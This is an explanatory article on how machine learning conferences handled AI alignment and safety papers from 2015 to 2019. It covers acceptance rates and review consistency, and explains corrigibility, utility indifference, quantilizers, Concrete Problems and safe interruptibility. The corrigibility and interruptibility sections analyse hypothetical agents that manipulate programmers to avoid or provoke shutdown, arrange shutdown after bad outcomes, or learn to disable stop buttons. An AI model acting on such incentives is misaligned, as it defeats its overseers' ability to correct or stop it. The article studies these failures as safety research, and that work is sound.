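# Acceptance of alignment and safety papers at top machine learning venues, 2015 to 2019

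## How machine learning conferences chose papers

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what the people they serve want, and AI safety is the wider effort to keep such systems from causing harm. Between 2015 and 2019, the leading machine learning conferences accepted a small number of papers on these subjects into their main programmes and published them in their proceedings. Many others appeared only as preprints, blog posts or workshop papers. Authors post preprints publicly without peer review, usually on the arXiv server. Workshop papers are presented at smaller meetings attached to a conference, where review is lighter and prestige lower.

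The main general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, known as NIPS through its 2017 meeting), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). This history also involves IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence), which covers AI in general, and UAI (the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence).

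In most sciences, researchers publish finished work in journals and use conferences to talk about it. Machine learning follows the custom of computer science, where a conference paper is a full, peer-reviewed article and usually the final publication. Conferences are attractive partly because their fixed deadlines bring a decision within months. Researchers' careers came to depend on these decisions. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the NIPS 2014 programme, warned in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that counts of "top-tier" conference papers risked becoming a stand-in for a researcher's quality and had begun to appear in companies' performance reviews.

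### Rewards, values and the meaning of "safety paper"

Much alignment research of the period models an AI system as an agent in a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to what the agent does. The agent looks for a policy, a choice of action in every state, that maximizes its total reward.

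In a simple example, a garden robot moves on six squares, arranged in two rows of three. It has to carry a parcel from one end of the bottom row to the other, and the square in between holds a flower bed. The designer's reward function gives 10 points for arriving and subtracts 1 for each step. Going straight across takes two steps and scores 8, while going around by the top row takes four steps and scores 6. So the robot crushes the flowers, which is the correct choice under its reward function. The owner cared about the flowers, but the designer left them out of the function. Value alignment means making a system's objective match what the people it serves want.

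Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover a reward function from behaviour. Suppose the robot watches the owner carry parcels, and she always takes the long way round. If she is maximising her own reward, she must lose at least 2 points by crossing the bed, or the short route would still be better. The robot cannot tell from her behaviour whether the penalty is 3 points or 300. A reward function of zero everywhere would also fit, since every route would be equally good. And if she walks round only out of habit, the robot will learn a preference she does not have. A grid like this is a toy environment, a small artificial task that researchers use to show that an idea can work.

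From here on, "safety paper" means a paper whose stated aim is to keep AI systems acting as people intend or to prevent harm from them. Other definitions give very different totals. For example, a conference might accept a proof about agents that let people switch them off, a method that stops a drone from crashing while it learns, a test for unfair loan decisions, and a faster inverse reinforcement learning algorithm for predicting taxi routes. Counting only value alignment gives one safety paper, going by the stated aim gives three, and including any technique useful for safety gives four. Counts of safety papers published since 2019 therefore mean little without their definitions.

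The conferences' own subject categories do not help identify alignment and safety papers. *The review process for NIPS 2016* (von Luxburg, Guyon and colleagues, 2016) lists the 62 subject areas available for submissions that year. One area covered privacy and security, and another covered robotics and control, but none covered safety or alignment. A paper on switching off robots would have had to be submitted under an area such as reinforcement learning.

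### From submission to decision

NeurIPS's *Reviewer, AC & SAC Guidelines* (2018) describe the conference's review process. Authors uploaded an anonymised paper of at most eight pages, excluding references, by 18 May. The organisers matched papers to reviewers using software and bids, in which reviewers marked the papers they wanted to read. Each reviewer had three weeks, ending on 11 July, to review four to six papers. Each review included an overall score from 1 to 10, where 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold, and a confidence score from 1 to 5. Neither reviewers nor area chairs could see who had written a paper.

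Authors had one week from 26 July to submit a rebuttal, a written reply to the reviewers. The reviewers then spent two weeks discussing each paper with its area chair, the senior reviewer who weighed the reviews and recommended a decision. Each area chair handled around 20 papers and explained each recommendation to the authors in a meta-review. Senior area chairs concentrated on borderline cases, and the programme chairs settled the final list at the end of August. Authors received the decisions on 5 September.

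For NIPS 2016, von Luxburg and colleagues replaced the single overall score with four scores (technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity), gave each paper almost six reviews on average, and had area chairs decide in pairs. For its 2019 conference, ICLR gave authors three weeks in November 2018 to respond to reviews, according to its *Guidance for Area Chairs*. *UAI 2016*, the call for papers by programme chairs Janzing and Ihler, allowed five days.

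It is unclear how much a rebuttal could help a paper. *Analysis of NIPS 2016 Peer-review Process*, another version of *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017), reports that reviewers' scores changed little after rebuttals. But decisions do not depend on scores alone, and a rebuttal may also persuade an area chair.

NeurIPS and ICML each accepted roughly one submission in four or five, and ICLR accepted about one in three. Organisers published some of the totals. Paper Copilot, an unofficial site that compiles conference statistics, fills most of the gaps in *NIPS statistics*, *ICML statistics* and *ICLR 2019 statistics*. Its totals can differ slightly from the organisers'.

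| Meeting | Submissions | Accepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2015 | 1,838 | 403 | 21.9% | Paper Copilot |
| NIPS 2016 | 2,406 | 568 | 23.6% | von Luxburg and colleagues |
| NIPS 2017 | 3,240 | 691 | 21.3% | Paper Copilot |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 4,856 | 1,009 | 20.8% | Paper Copilot |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 6,614 | 1,428 | 21.6% | NeurIPS |
| ICML 2015 | 1,037 | 270 | 26.0% | Paper Copilot |
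| ICML 2017 | 1,676 | 434 | 25.9% | Paper Copilot |
| ICML 2018 | 2,473 | 621 | 25.1% | Paper Copilot |
| ICML 2019 | 3,424 | 774 | 22.6% | Synced (2019) |
| ICLR 2018 | 1,013 | 337 | 33.3% | Paper Copilot |
| ICLR 2019 | 1,579 | 502 | 31.8% | Paper Copilot |

The NeurIPS 2019 row is based on the 6,614 submissions that remained when decisions went out, out of 6,743 originally submitted. The ICLR totals include withdrawn papers, 160 of them in 2019. Submissions to NeurIPS more than tripled over the period, but the acceptance rate hardly changed because the number of accepted papers grew about as fast.

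### What reviewers asked for

The 2014 NIPS reviewer instructions, reprinted by Cortes and Lawrence, listed four criteria, and the 2018 and 2019 instructions repeated them almost word for word. Quality meant that a paper was technically sound and supported its claims with theory or experiments. Clarity meant that an expert could reproduce the results from the text. Originality depended on whether the problem or method was new and whether the paper explained how it differed from earlier work. Significance depended on whether other people were likely to use the ideas and whether the paper advanced the state of the art "in a demonstrable way".

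In practice, reviewers relied mainly on proofs and experimental results. A theorem with a correct proof could establish quality, and a surprising or general theorem could also establish originality and significance. Experimental papers usually compared a new method with existing ones, called baselines. A state-of-the-art result, meaning a better score than any published before on a shared test, was evidence of significance. In its 2013 criteria, NeurIPS stated that an empirical paper should beat the best existing algorithm in some respect, such as accuracy, speed, memory or ease of use, since a reviewer might otherwise wonder why it was worth publishing. A copy of the conference's 2016 *Call for paper* lists wrong proofs and insufficient experiments among the flaws that could lead to rejection whatever a submission's other merits.

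On the review form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2019), reviewers stated what would make them raise their score. The sample answers included adding comparisons to named baselines, finding another dataset and relaxing a theorem's assumptions. Strong results could also make up for weakness elsewhere. In one published meta-review from NeurIPS (2019), the area chair noted complaints about the novelty of the methods but recommended the paper because its state-of-the-art implementation would be useful to practitioners.

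In 2018, however, the organisers told reviewers to prefer solid technical papers that explored new territory over small advances in the state of the art, and in 2019 they listed critiques of the field's own goals among the contributions worth publishing. ICLR's *Guidance for Reviewers* for 2019 went further, warning that work on little-studied questions tends to have less polished results and that reviewers often end up "excessively penalizing papers that explore underexplored topics". This matters for safety papers because one that defines a new problem may have no earlier method to beat and no shared test, and so can offer only a theorem, a toy environment or an argument. The written rules allowed reviewers to accept such papers, but ICLR's warning suggests that its organisers did not trust them to do so.

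In 2018 and 2019, NeurIPS reprinted, as an example of a good review, one of a paper on safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must avoid dangerous states while it learns. The reviewer called the problem very important and short of good solutions, and praised the algorithm for outperforming its baseline. The reviewer also complained that the paper was hard to follow and discussed earlier work in too little depth, that its theorems might not give useful guarantees, and that the experiments used "quite a simple toy domain".

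### Which reviews can be read today

NIPS published reviews of the papers it accepted, a policy it announced in its 2013 *Reviewer Instructions*. In the 2018 and 2019 guidelines, the conference promised to release meta-reviews as well, without reviewers' names. Reviews of rejected papers stayed private. Even in 2021, when NeurIPS first ran its whole process on the public platform OpenReview, outsiders could read them only if the authors opted in. The 2016 chairs held an exhibition of rejected papers for authors who wished to take part, because they thought a process of that size was bound to reject some excellent papers.

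Throughout the later part of the period, ICLR used OpenReview and kept the reviews of both accepted and rejected submissions public, so Paper Copilot can give average scores for both groups. In 2019, accepted papers averaged 6.58 and rejected papers averaged 4.76. The two groups' scores overlapped a good deal, with one paper accepted at an average of 3.6 and another rejected at 7.0.

ICML appears to have left no comparable archive. Paper Copilot takes its ICML figures for 2017 to 2019 from the conference's website and proceedings, and cites OpenReview only for later meetings. The public record for IJCAI and UAI in these years also seems to consist only of the papers.

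Outside ICLR, most of the reviews still available are of accepted papers. The review of the safe-learning paper complained about a toy domain and doubtful guarantees, but NIPS accepted the paper and posted the review in its archive. Similar complaints may have kept other papers out, but the reviews that could confirm this are not public. To outsiders, a rejected NIPS submission also looks the same as a preprint that was never submitted. Unless the authors or another source mention a rejection, a paper's absence from the proceedings is not evidence of one.

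### Two committees judging the same papers

A conference's decision depends partly on the paper and partly on who reviews it. NeurIPS has twice measured the effect of who reviews it. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence picked about 10 per cent of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Authors wrote a rebuttal to each committee, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. The 2021 programme chairs repeated the test on a larger scale and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They created a hidden copy of each selected paper and did not tell the reviewers that a second committee existed.

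| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one committee only | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither, or withdrawn | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about 49% | about 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

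If each committee accepted a share *p* of papers by lottery, the two would disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 35.1 per cent at the 2021 acceptance rate of 0.227. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but not by a wide margin, and a rerun would have changed about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 sample was small, so Cortes and Lawrence gave a wide range, 38 to 64 per cent, for the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept. In 2021 some authors wrote a rebuttal only for the copy with the better scores, which may have skewed the results somewhat.

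Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. They modelled each score as the sum of the judgement of the paper that all reviewers share, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed the effect of generosity, the remaining variance was split almost equally between shared judgement (1.28) and personal opinion (1.27). When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs why two committees had reached different decisions on a paper, 48 per cent of the answers were that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a faulty proof or close prior work that the other had missed.

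Before anyone read it, a typical 2021 submission had about a 23 per cent chance of being accepted by a given committee. The chance was about 49 per cent if another committee had accepted it and about 15 per cent if another had rejected it. An acceptance was therefore stronger evidence about a paper than a rejection, but neither was strong. The experiments took place at NeurIPS, but ICLR was probably similar. *The Review Lottery* (2026) modelled accept decisions at ICLR from 2017 to 2025, and its simulated pairs of three-reviewer committees disagreed about as often as the real NeurIPS committees did in 2021.

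None of this shows whether reviewers treated safety papers fairly. Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistent decisions can be consistently wrong. If most reviewers disliked some type of paper, both committees would reject it, and their decisions would count as agreement. A comparison by subject could reveal such a bias. Von Luxburg and colleagues and the later analysis of NIPS 2016 both looked for bias between research areas and saw none, but safety was not one of the areas, so a bias against safety papers would not have shown up.

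Many rejected papers were later published elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 submissions that NIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680 of them. Other venues had published 427, including 33 at ICML, 14 at IJCAI, 13 at ICLR and 11 at UAI, and 15 had been accepted at a later NeurIPS. Another 177 were only on arXiv. One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted papers.

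## 2015 and 2016: Workshop papers, technical reports and research agendas

At the start of 2015, only a few researchers worked on how people could keep control of very capable AI systems, and they published most of their work outside the main conferences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studied the problem mathematically and released much of its work as technical reports on its website. One set of reports described its research agenda, which included how an agent should make decisions and reason about mathematical facts it has not yet proved.

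These researchers got some outside review at workshops. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs a large annual conference on AI in general, hosted the first International Workshop on AI and Ethics in Austin, Texas, in January 2015, and a successor workshop at its 2016 conference. In 2016, ICML and NIPS each hosted a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. These two workshops covered topics closer to ordinary machine learning, such as how a classifier behaves on data unlike its training data, and they attracted people who did not think of themselves as safety researchers.

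In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, to distribute as grants. FLI had organised an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, which more than 8,000 people signed. In its first round it awarded about $7 million, some of it spread over several years, to projects chosen by a panel of AI researchers whom it did not name. Some of the money went to organisations already working on long-term risks, such as MIRI, but much of it went to university groups, including ones at Berkeley, Stanford, Oregon State and Oxford, often for shorter-term projects. One grant supported Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, while he worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which became the best-known research agenda of the period.

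Some of this funding led to papers in the main proceedings, though not all of them were safety papers. Jacob Steinhardt and two co-authors used FLI money for a NIPS 2016 paper on getting reliable ratings from a crowd in which most of the raters may be careless or dishonest. This problem matters for supervising AI systems, but it also matters to anyone who pays crowdworkers, and a reviewer could judge the paper without any view on AI risk.

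### "Corrigibility" and the shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, MIRI's contribution to the 2015 workshop, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build an agent that lets its programmers correct it. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, repairs its safety measures or reports when they break, and makes any new agents it builds corrigible too.

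In the standard model, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, where a utility function assigns a number to each outcome. For almost any such function, the agent expects a higher score if it keeps running and keeps its current goals. It therefore has a reason to resist correction, even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it different goals. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to look for ways to mislead people. They rejected adding penalties for deception because the agent would then search for ways that the penalties did not cover.

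They studied a small version of the question, the shutdown problem. An agent takes one action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a second action. The programmers have written a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a second function, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two so that the agent:

1. shuts down if the programmers press the button;
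2. has no incentive to stop them from pressing it;
3. has no incentive to get them to press it;
4. has an incentive to make sure that any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursues U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that this fails if the reward for shutting down is too low or too high. Suppose that an agent can earn 10 points by working normally and that there is a 50 per cent chance that the programmers will press the button. For a cost of 1 point off its normal work, it can talk them out of it, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent, or provoke them, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. Its expected score then depends on the reward for shutting down:

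| Reward for shutting down | Work normally | Talk them out of it | Provoke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the reward for being turned off is 4, the agent manipulates its programmers to stay on. If the reward is 20, it might do something harmful to make them turn it off. It leaves the button alone only when staying on and being turned off are worth about the same.

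A fixed reward cannot stay balanced for long, because an agent's prospects change. If it wins a lottery, it suddenly has more to lose from shutdown. Armstrong, a co-author at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a method called utility indifference that adjusts the balance automatically. In the version that the paper analyses, the agent receives U_S plus a correction after a button press, and the correction depends on its first action, *a*:

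f(*a*) = E[U_N | not pressed, *a*] − E[U_S | pressed, *a*]

Here E means expected value. The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Adding f(*a*) to the expected value of U_S leaves E[U_N | not pressed, *a*], so the agent expects the same total whether or not the programmers press the button. It will not give up any utility, however little, just to change the chance of a press. The correction does not depend on the agent's second action, so the agent still shuts down when they press the button.

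The same cancellation causes the method's first failure. U_S no longer affects the agent's first decision, so the agent acts as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop on a shutdown command, but it will not if that takes even slightly more effort. This choice may have very low utility under U_S, but the correction cancels the loss. The method therefore fails the fourth requirement completely.

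The second failure, which Soares and colleagues describe as managing the news, is that the agent may arrange to be shut down after a bad outcome. Suppose that U_N gives the agent 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 points after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. This behavior could be dangerous in a richer setting, where an agent that cannot reach its button might commit to doing damage after any bad outcome so that its programmers would shut it down.

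Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the second failure. They were less hopeful about the first, because compensating the agent for what it loses through shutdown is central to the method. Armstrong's original version avoids the first failure but makes agents act on incorrect beliefs and accept bad gambles. The paper also assumes that someone can write U_S. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping its machines at once, but dismantling the site safely could require part of the agent to keep running for days. The paper concludes that no solution yet exists and that a future one will probably look nothing like this framework.

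*Corrigibility* contained proofs, but they mostly showed that a proposal does not work, and few machine learning researchers had heard of the problem. MIRI announced in October 2014 that the workshop had accepted the paper (*New paper*, 2014). No public record shows whether it was ever submitted to a larger conference. One such conference, UAI, accepted a related paper in 2016, on agents that people can safely interrupt during learning.

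### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of MIRI presented another proposal at the 2016 AAAI workshop. She argued that an agent searching for the best action according to a flawed utility function will tend to find one that exploits the flaw. She proposed an agent that optimizes less strongly, which she named a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in its place, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top share *q*.

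Suppose a person chooses among 1,000 possible actions with equal probability, and one of them scores very well but is secretly a disaster. The person picks it 0.1 per cent of the time, while a maximiser may pick it every time. A quantilizer with *q* set to 1 per cent picks at random among the ten highest-scoring actions, so it causes the disaster at most 10 per cent of the time. In general, a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, whatever form the harm takes.

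The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people acting in the agent's place would cause a catastrophe one time in a thousand, a hundredfold increase could raise that to one in ten. A smaller *q* makes the agent more effective but weakens the bound. Still, the argument is short and general, and it does not require anyone to know in advance what the utility function has left out.

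### "Logical Induction"

MIRI's most substantial result of the period was *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues released in September 2016. It concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to assign probability 1 to every logical consequence of its beliefs. For example, a person who has not computed a distant digit of π might reasonably give it a 10 per cent chance of being a 7, but the standard rules permit only 0 or 1.

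Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market. For each statement, traders can buy a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30 per cent. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out in time polynomial in the number of days the market has run. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

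The paper proves that an algorithm can meet this criterion. Each day, the algorithm gives every trader on a growing list a limited budget, combines them into one trader, and finds prices at which that trader cannot make a profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

Many other good properties follow from the criterion, since each failure of reasoning would give some trader a way to make money. If prices for provable statements of a recognisable type stayed low, a trader could keep buying them and collect once they were proved. So the algorithm learns to give such statements high probabilities, often long before anyone proves them. Its probabilities settle over time and become consistent with one another. For digits that look random to every efficient trader, it learns to give each possible value a probability of 10 per cent. It also forms accurate beliefs about its own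 current probabilities and learns to trust its future ones. Earlier approaches had struggled to combine these abilities with logical consistency.

The results concern behaviour in the limit, and the proofs put no useful bound on how long a reasoner must wait for the good behaviour to appear. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on any interesting problem, so a reviewer looking for a method that practitioners could use would not have found one.

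The length of *Logical Induction* was another obstacle. With its proofs, the paper runs to well over a hundred pages, while NIPS submissions were limited to eight. A shorter version passed peer review and appeared in 2017 as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* at TARK (Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge). TARK is a small conference for logicians, economists and computer scientists, and its regular participants already cared about the question.

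### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design of AI systems. They thought that discussions of superintelligent machines often became speculative and imprecise, and that the same problems could be studied in existing systems.

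"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective, which leads to negative side effects and to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The designer may be able to recognise good behaviour, but checking for it may take too much time or other resources to do often (scalable oversight). Or the objective may be right and the learning may go wrong, either because the system tries something dangerous to learn (safe exploration) or because its surroundings differ from its training data (distributional shift). The paper illustrates all five problems with an office-cleaning robot and proposes experiments for each.

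| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is faster | Have an agent move a block past randomly placed vases, without telling it to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes, if its reward depends on seeing no mess | Put agents in simulations where they can distort their own perception |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone, because it cannot ask about every object | Show the agent its reward in only 10 per cent of episodes, first in simple control tasks and then in Atari games |
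| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens | Build a set of toy environments with many kinds of avoidable catastrophe |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office | Train a speech recogniser that knows when noise or an unfamiliar accent has made it unreliable |

Much of the paper consists of possible solutions and reasons why the first version of each will not work. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the robot for any difference between the present state of the world and the starting state. But then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing things. The designer could instead compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This is better, but doing nothing may be a bad baseline for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.

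A third idea is to limit the robot's influence by penalizing its empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how precisely an agent can control its future. Empowerment doesn't measure how much the agent's actions matter, so a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it. The penalty could even lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove its option of smashing it later.

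For oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a variant of an existing task in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time but is scored on everything it does. Researchers could measure progress in the usual way, by comparing new algorithms with a baseline that ignores the episodes without rewards. The other sections follow a similar pattern, giving a graduate student several projects to choose from.

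### Why the agenda had no obvious conference

All this made *Concrete Problems* useful to other researchers, but it contained no theorem and no results from the experiments it proposed. Under that year's NIPS criteria, a paper that collects open problems might have scored well on potential impact, but reviewers would have had little technical work to assess. *Concrete Problems* would also have had to lose most of its contents to fit into eight pages. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which tests three of the five problems against real-world cases, describes the original as a taxonomy built on a survey of 170 papers.

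*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* seems to have been written for a different audience. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and said it was meant to ground safety concerns in real machine learning research. He called the five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. Years later, the founders of Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and Olah helped to start, discussed the paper in a recorded conversation. One founder called it "almost a kind of political project" and said that many researchers did not take safety seriously at the time. The plan was to list problems that people already agreed were reasonable and to find credible authors at several institutions. The same founder had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper, and thought in hindsight that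 the list of problems had not held up very well but that building consensus had mattered.

None of these accounts mentions a conference. The paper thanks the Google Brain team for encouraging the authors to publish but does not name an intended venue, and Google's publications page lists it as a preprint. If the aim was to persuade colleagues quickly, a preprint and a post on Google's blog would have done that without months of review. There is no evidence that any conference rejected it.

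### Mainstream research or work that nobody else would do

*Concrete Problems* credits MIRI with studying some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" but notes that MIRI had not focused much on modern machine learning. In a 2017 interview, after he had moved to OpenAI, Amodei accepted that a badly designed AI system could in principle destroy humanity (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). But he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the likely outcome, or that avoiding it would require solving some extremely hard mathematical problem. He thought the same kinds of failure could occur in a very powerful system and in a simple agent playing a video game, so researchers could learn about the powerful system by studying the simple agent.

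*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) records the research strategy that followed from this. Amodei wanted safety work to be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, even for someone unconcerned with long-term risks, so that experiments would show researchers when they were wrong. Such work would also suit the main conferences better, since reviewers could value the method without sharing the author's worries.

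One objection to the strategy is that industry will do safety work anyway if it is useful to everyone. Amodei answered that research on safety and transparency brings more benefit in the long run than in the short run, so companies will do too little of it. He also thought the field had more promising directions than researchers, so the choice of direction depended a good deal on what individual researchers happened to find interesting.

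A donor who compared safety organisations at the end of 2016 weighed the same trade-off. The donor thought *Concrete Problems* was arguably the best paper of the year, but also thought that research agendas accumulate less than theorems, because a new agenda often replaces an old one. The donor valued MIRI's mathematics highly because almost nobody else would have produced it, though developers might build general AI in a way that made it irrelevant. The donor was less keen on MIRI's plan to do more machine learning research, which mainstream researchers could do, although most of them had not. The donor chose to support both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, whose work seemed more likely to be useful, but leaned somewhat towards MIRI. In 2018, MIRI made its work harder for outsiders to judge by deciding to keep most of its results private by default.

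## 2016: Safe interruptibility at UAI and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning at NIPS

Soares and colleagues had looked for an agent that would let people shut it down even if they had given it the wrong goals, but did not find one. A year later, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong answered the narrower question of whether people could occasionally stop an agent during training without teaching it to avoid interruptions. They assumed that the designer had written the right reward function. UAI accepted the paper for its June meeting in New York (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016).

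### Keeping interruptions out of the task

Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the walk to the door, trying to fetch a box earns 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from experience will stay indoors and sort. The person only wanted to get the robot out of the rain, but the interruptions have changed its task. In a worse case, the robot might learn to disable its stop button.

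Armstrong's earlier method, utility indifference, paid the agent for what it lost through shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong instead made the interruption part of the agent, so that it temporarily replaces the agent's own choice of action. Their scheme has three parts. The first is a function I, which takes the history so far and returns 1 if the agent should stop what it is doing and 0 if it should carry on (values in between are also possible). The second is an interruption policy, π^INT, such as "stand still" or "step back from the cliff". The third is a number θ_t between 0 and 1, which limits how often the agent obeys at step t. The interruption operator combines them with the agent's ordinary policy π to give the probability of each action *a* after a history *h*:

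INT^θ(π)(*a* | *h*) = θ_t I(*h*) π^INT(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θ_t I(*h*)) π(*a* | *h*)

If someone has pressed the button and θ_t is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy with 90 per cent probability and its own policy otherwise. The remaining 10 per cent allows the agent to keep learning. If a person always stopped the robot at the door, it would never learn the value of carrying boxes. Orseau and Armstrong required θ_t to approach 1 over time, so that the agent eventually obeys almost always.

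Safe interruptibility is defined by how an agent would perform if, after it had learned through many interruptions, they stopped for good. The measure is the gap between the reward the agent could expect from then on and the reward the best possible policy would collect from the same position. The agent's policy is safely interruptible if, for any interruption policy and any timing of the interruptions, this gap shrinks to zero over time for some sequence of θ_t that approaches 1. A weaker version only requires the average gap to shrink to zero. In both versions, the agent should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

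An agent that does the best it can given the interruptions fails this test. Suppose that in one state it can collect 0.9 and stay, or collect 1 and move to a second state, where it can collect another 1 and move back. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, going back and forth is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and staying put is worth 1.8. Now suppose that at least half the time the agent is in the second state, an operator forces it to take an action that gives no reward. Going back and forth is then worth no more than 1.75, so the agent does better by staying put. It is never interrupted again, but its policy remains worth 0.2 less than the best policy without interruptions.

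### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two textbook reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(*s*, *a*), which estimate the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, the agent sees a reward *r* and a new state *s′* and moves the table entry towards a target. The targets are:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*), where the maximum is over all actions *a′* available in the new state;
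- Sarsa: *r* + γ Q(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* is the action that the agent actually takes next.

The discount factor γ sets how much the next step counts relative to this one, and in the two-state example it is 0.5. Suppose the agent has just earned 1 by moving to the second state, and its table holds the correct values for acting without interruptions. In the second state, the best action is worth 2 and the action the operator forces is worth 1. Q-learning uses the best action, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 whether or not the operator steps in. Sarsa uses the forced action and gets 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. As the interruptions continue, Sarsa learns what moving is worth when the operator interrupts, and the agent settles in the first state.

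Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under its usual convergence conditions, and that Sarsa is not, even in the weaker sense. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible in the stronger sense, like Q-learning. When an interruption occurs, the agent updates its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one it had to take.

The proofs depend on exploration, because Q-learning finds the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The agent explores by acting at random with probability ε, which must shrink to zero so that the agent eventually acts on what it has learned. Interruptions reduce exploration further. Orseau and Armstrong let both ε and the chance of ignoring an interruption, 1 − θ, shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* counts the agent's visits to a state. The chance of trying any given action on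 the *n*th visit is then at least a constant times 1/*n*. Because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, a standard result in probability theory guarantees that the agent tries each action infinitely often.

The schedule lets the agent ignore many early interruptions. If 1 − θ is exactly 1/√*n*, the agent ignores every button press on its first visit to a state and one in ten on its hundredth. The designer can multiply 1/√*n* by a small constant such as 0.01, so that the agent obeys 99 per cent of the time from the start, but then it explores much less where people often interrupt it. The guarantee concerns what the agent learns in the long run, so an operator also needs another safeguard for the first time a robot rolls towards a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

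### An ideal agent that accepts interruptions

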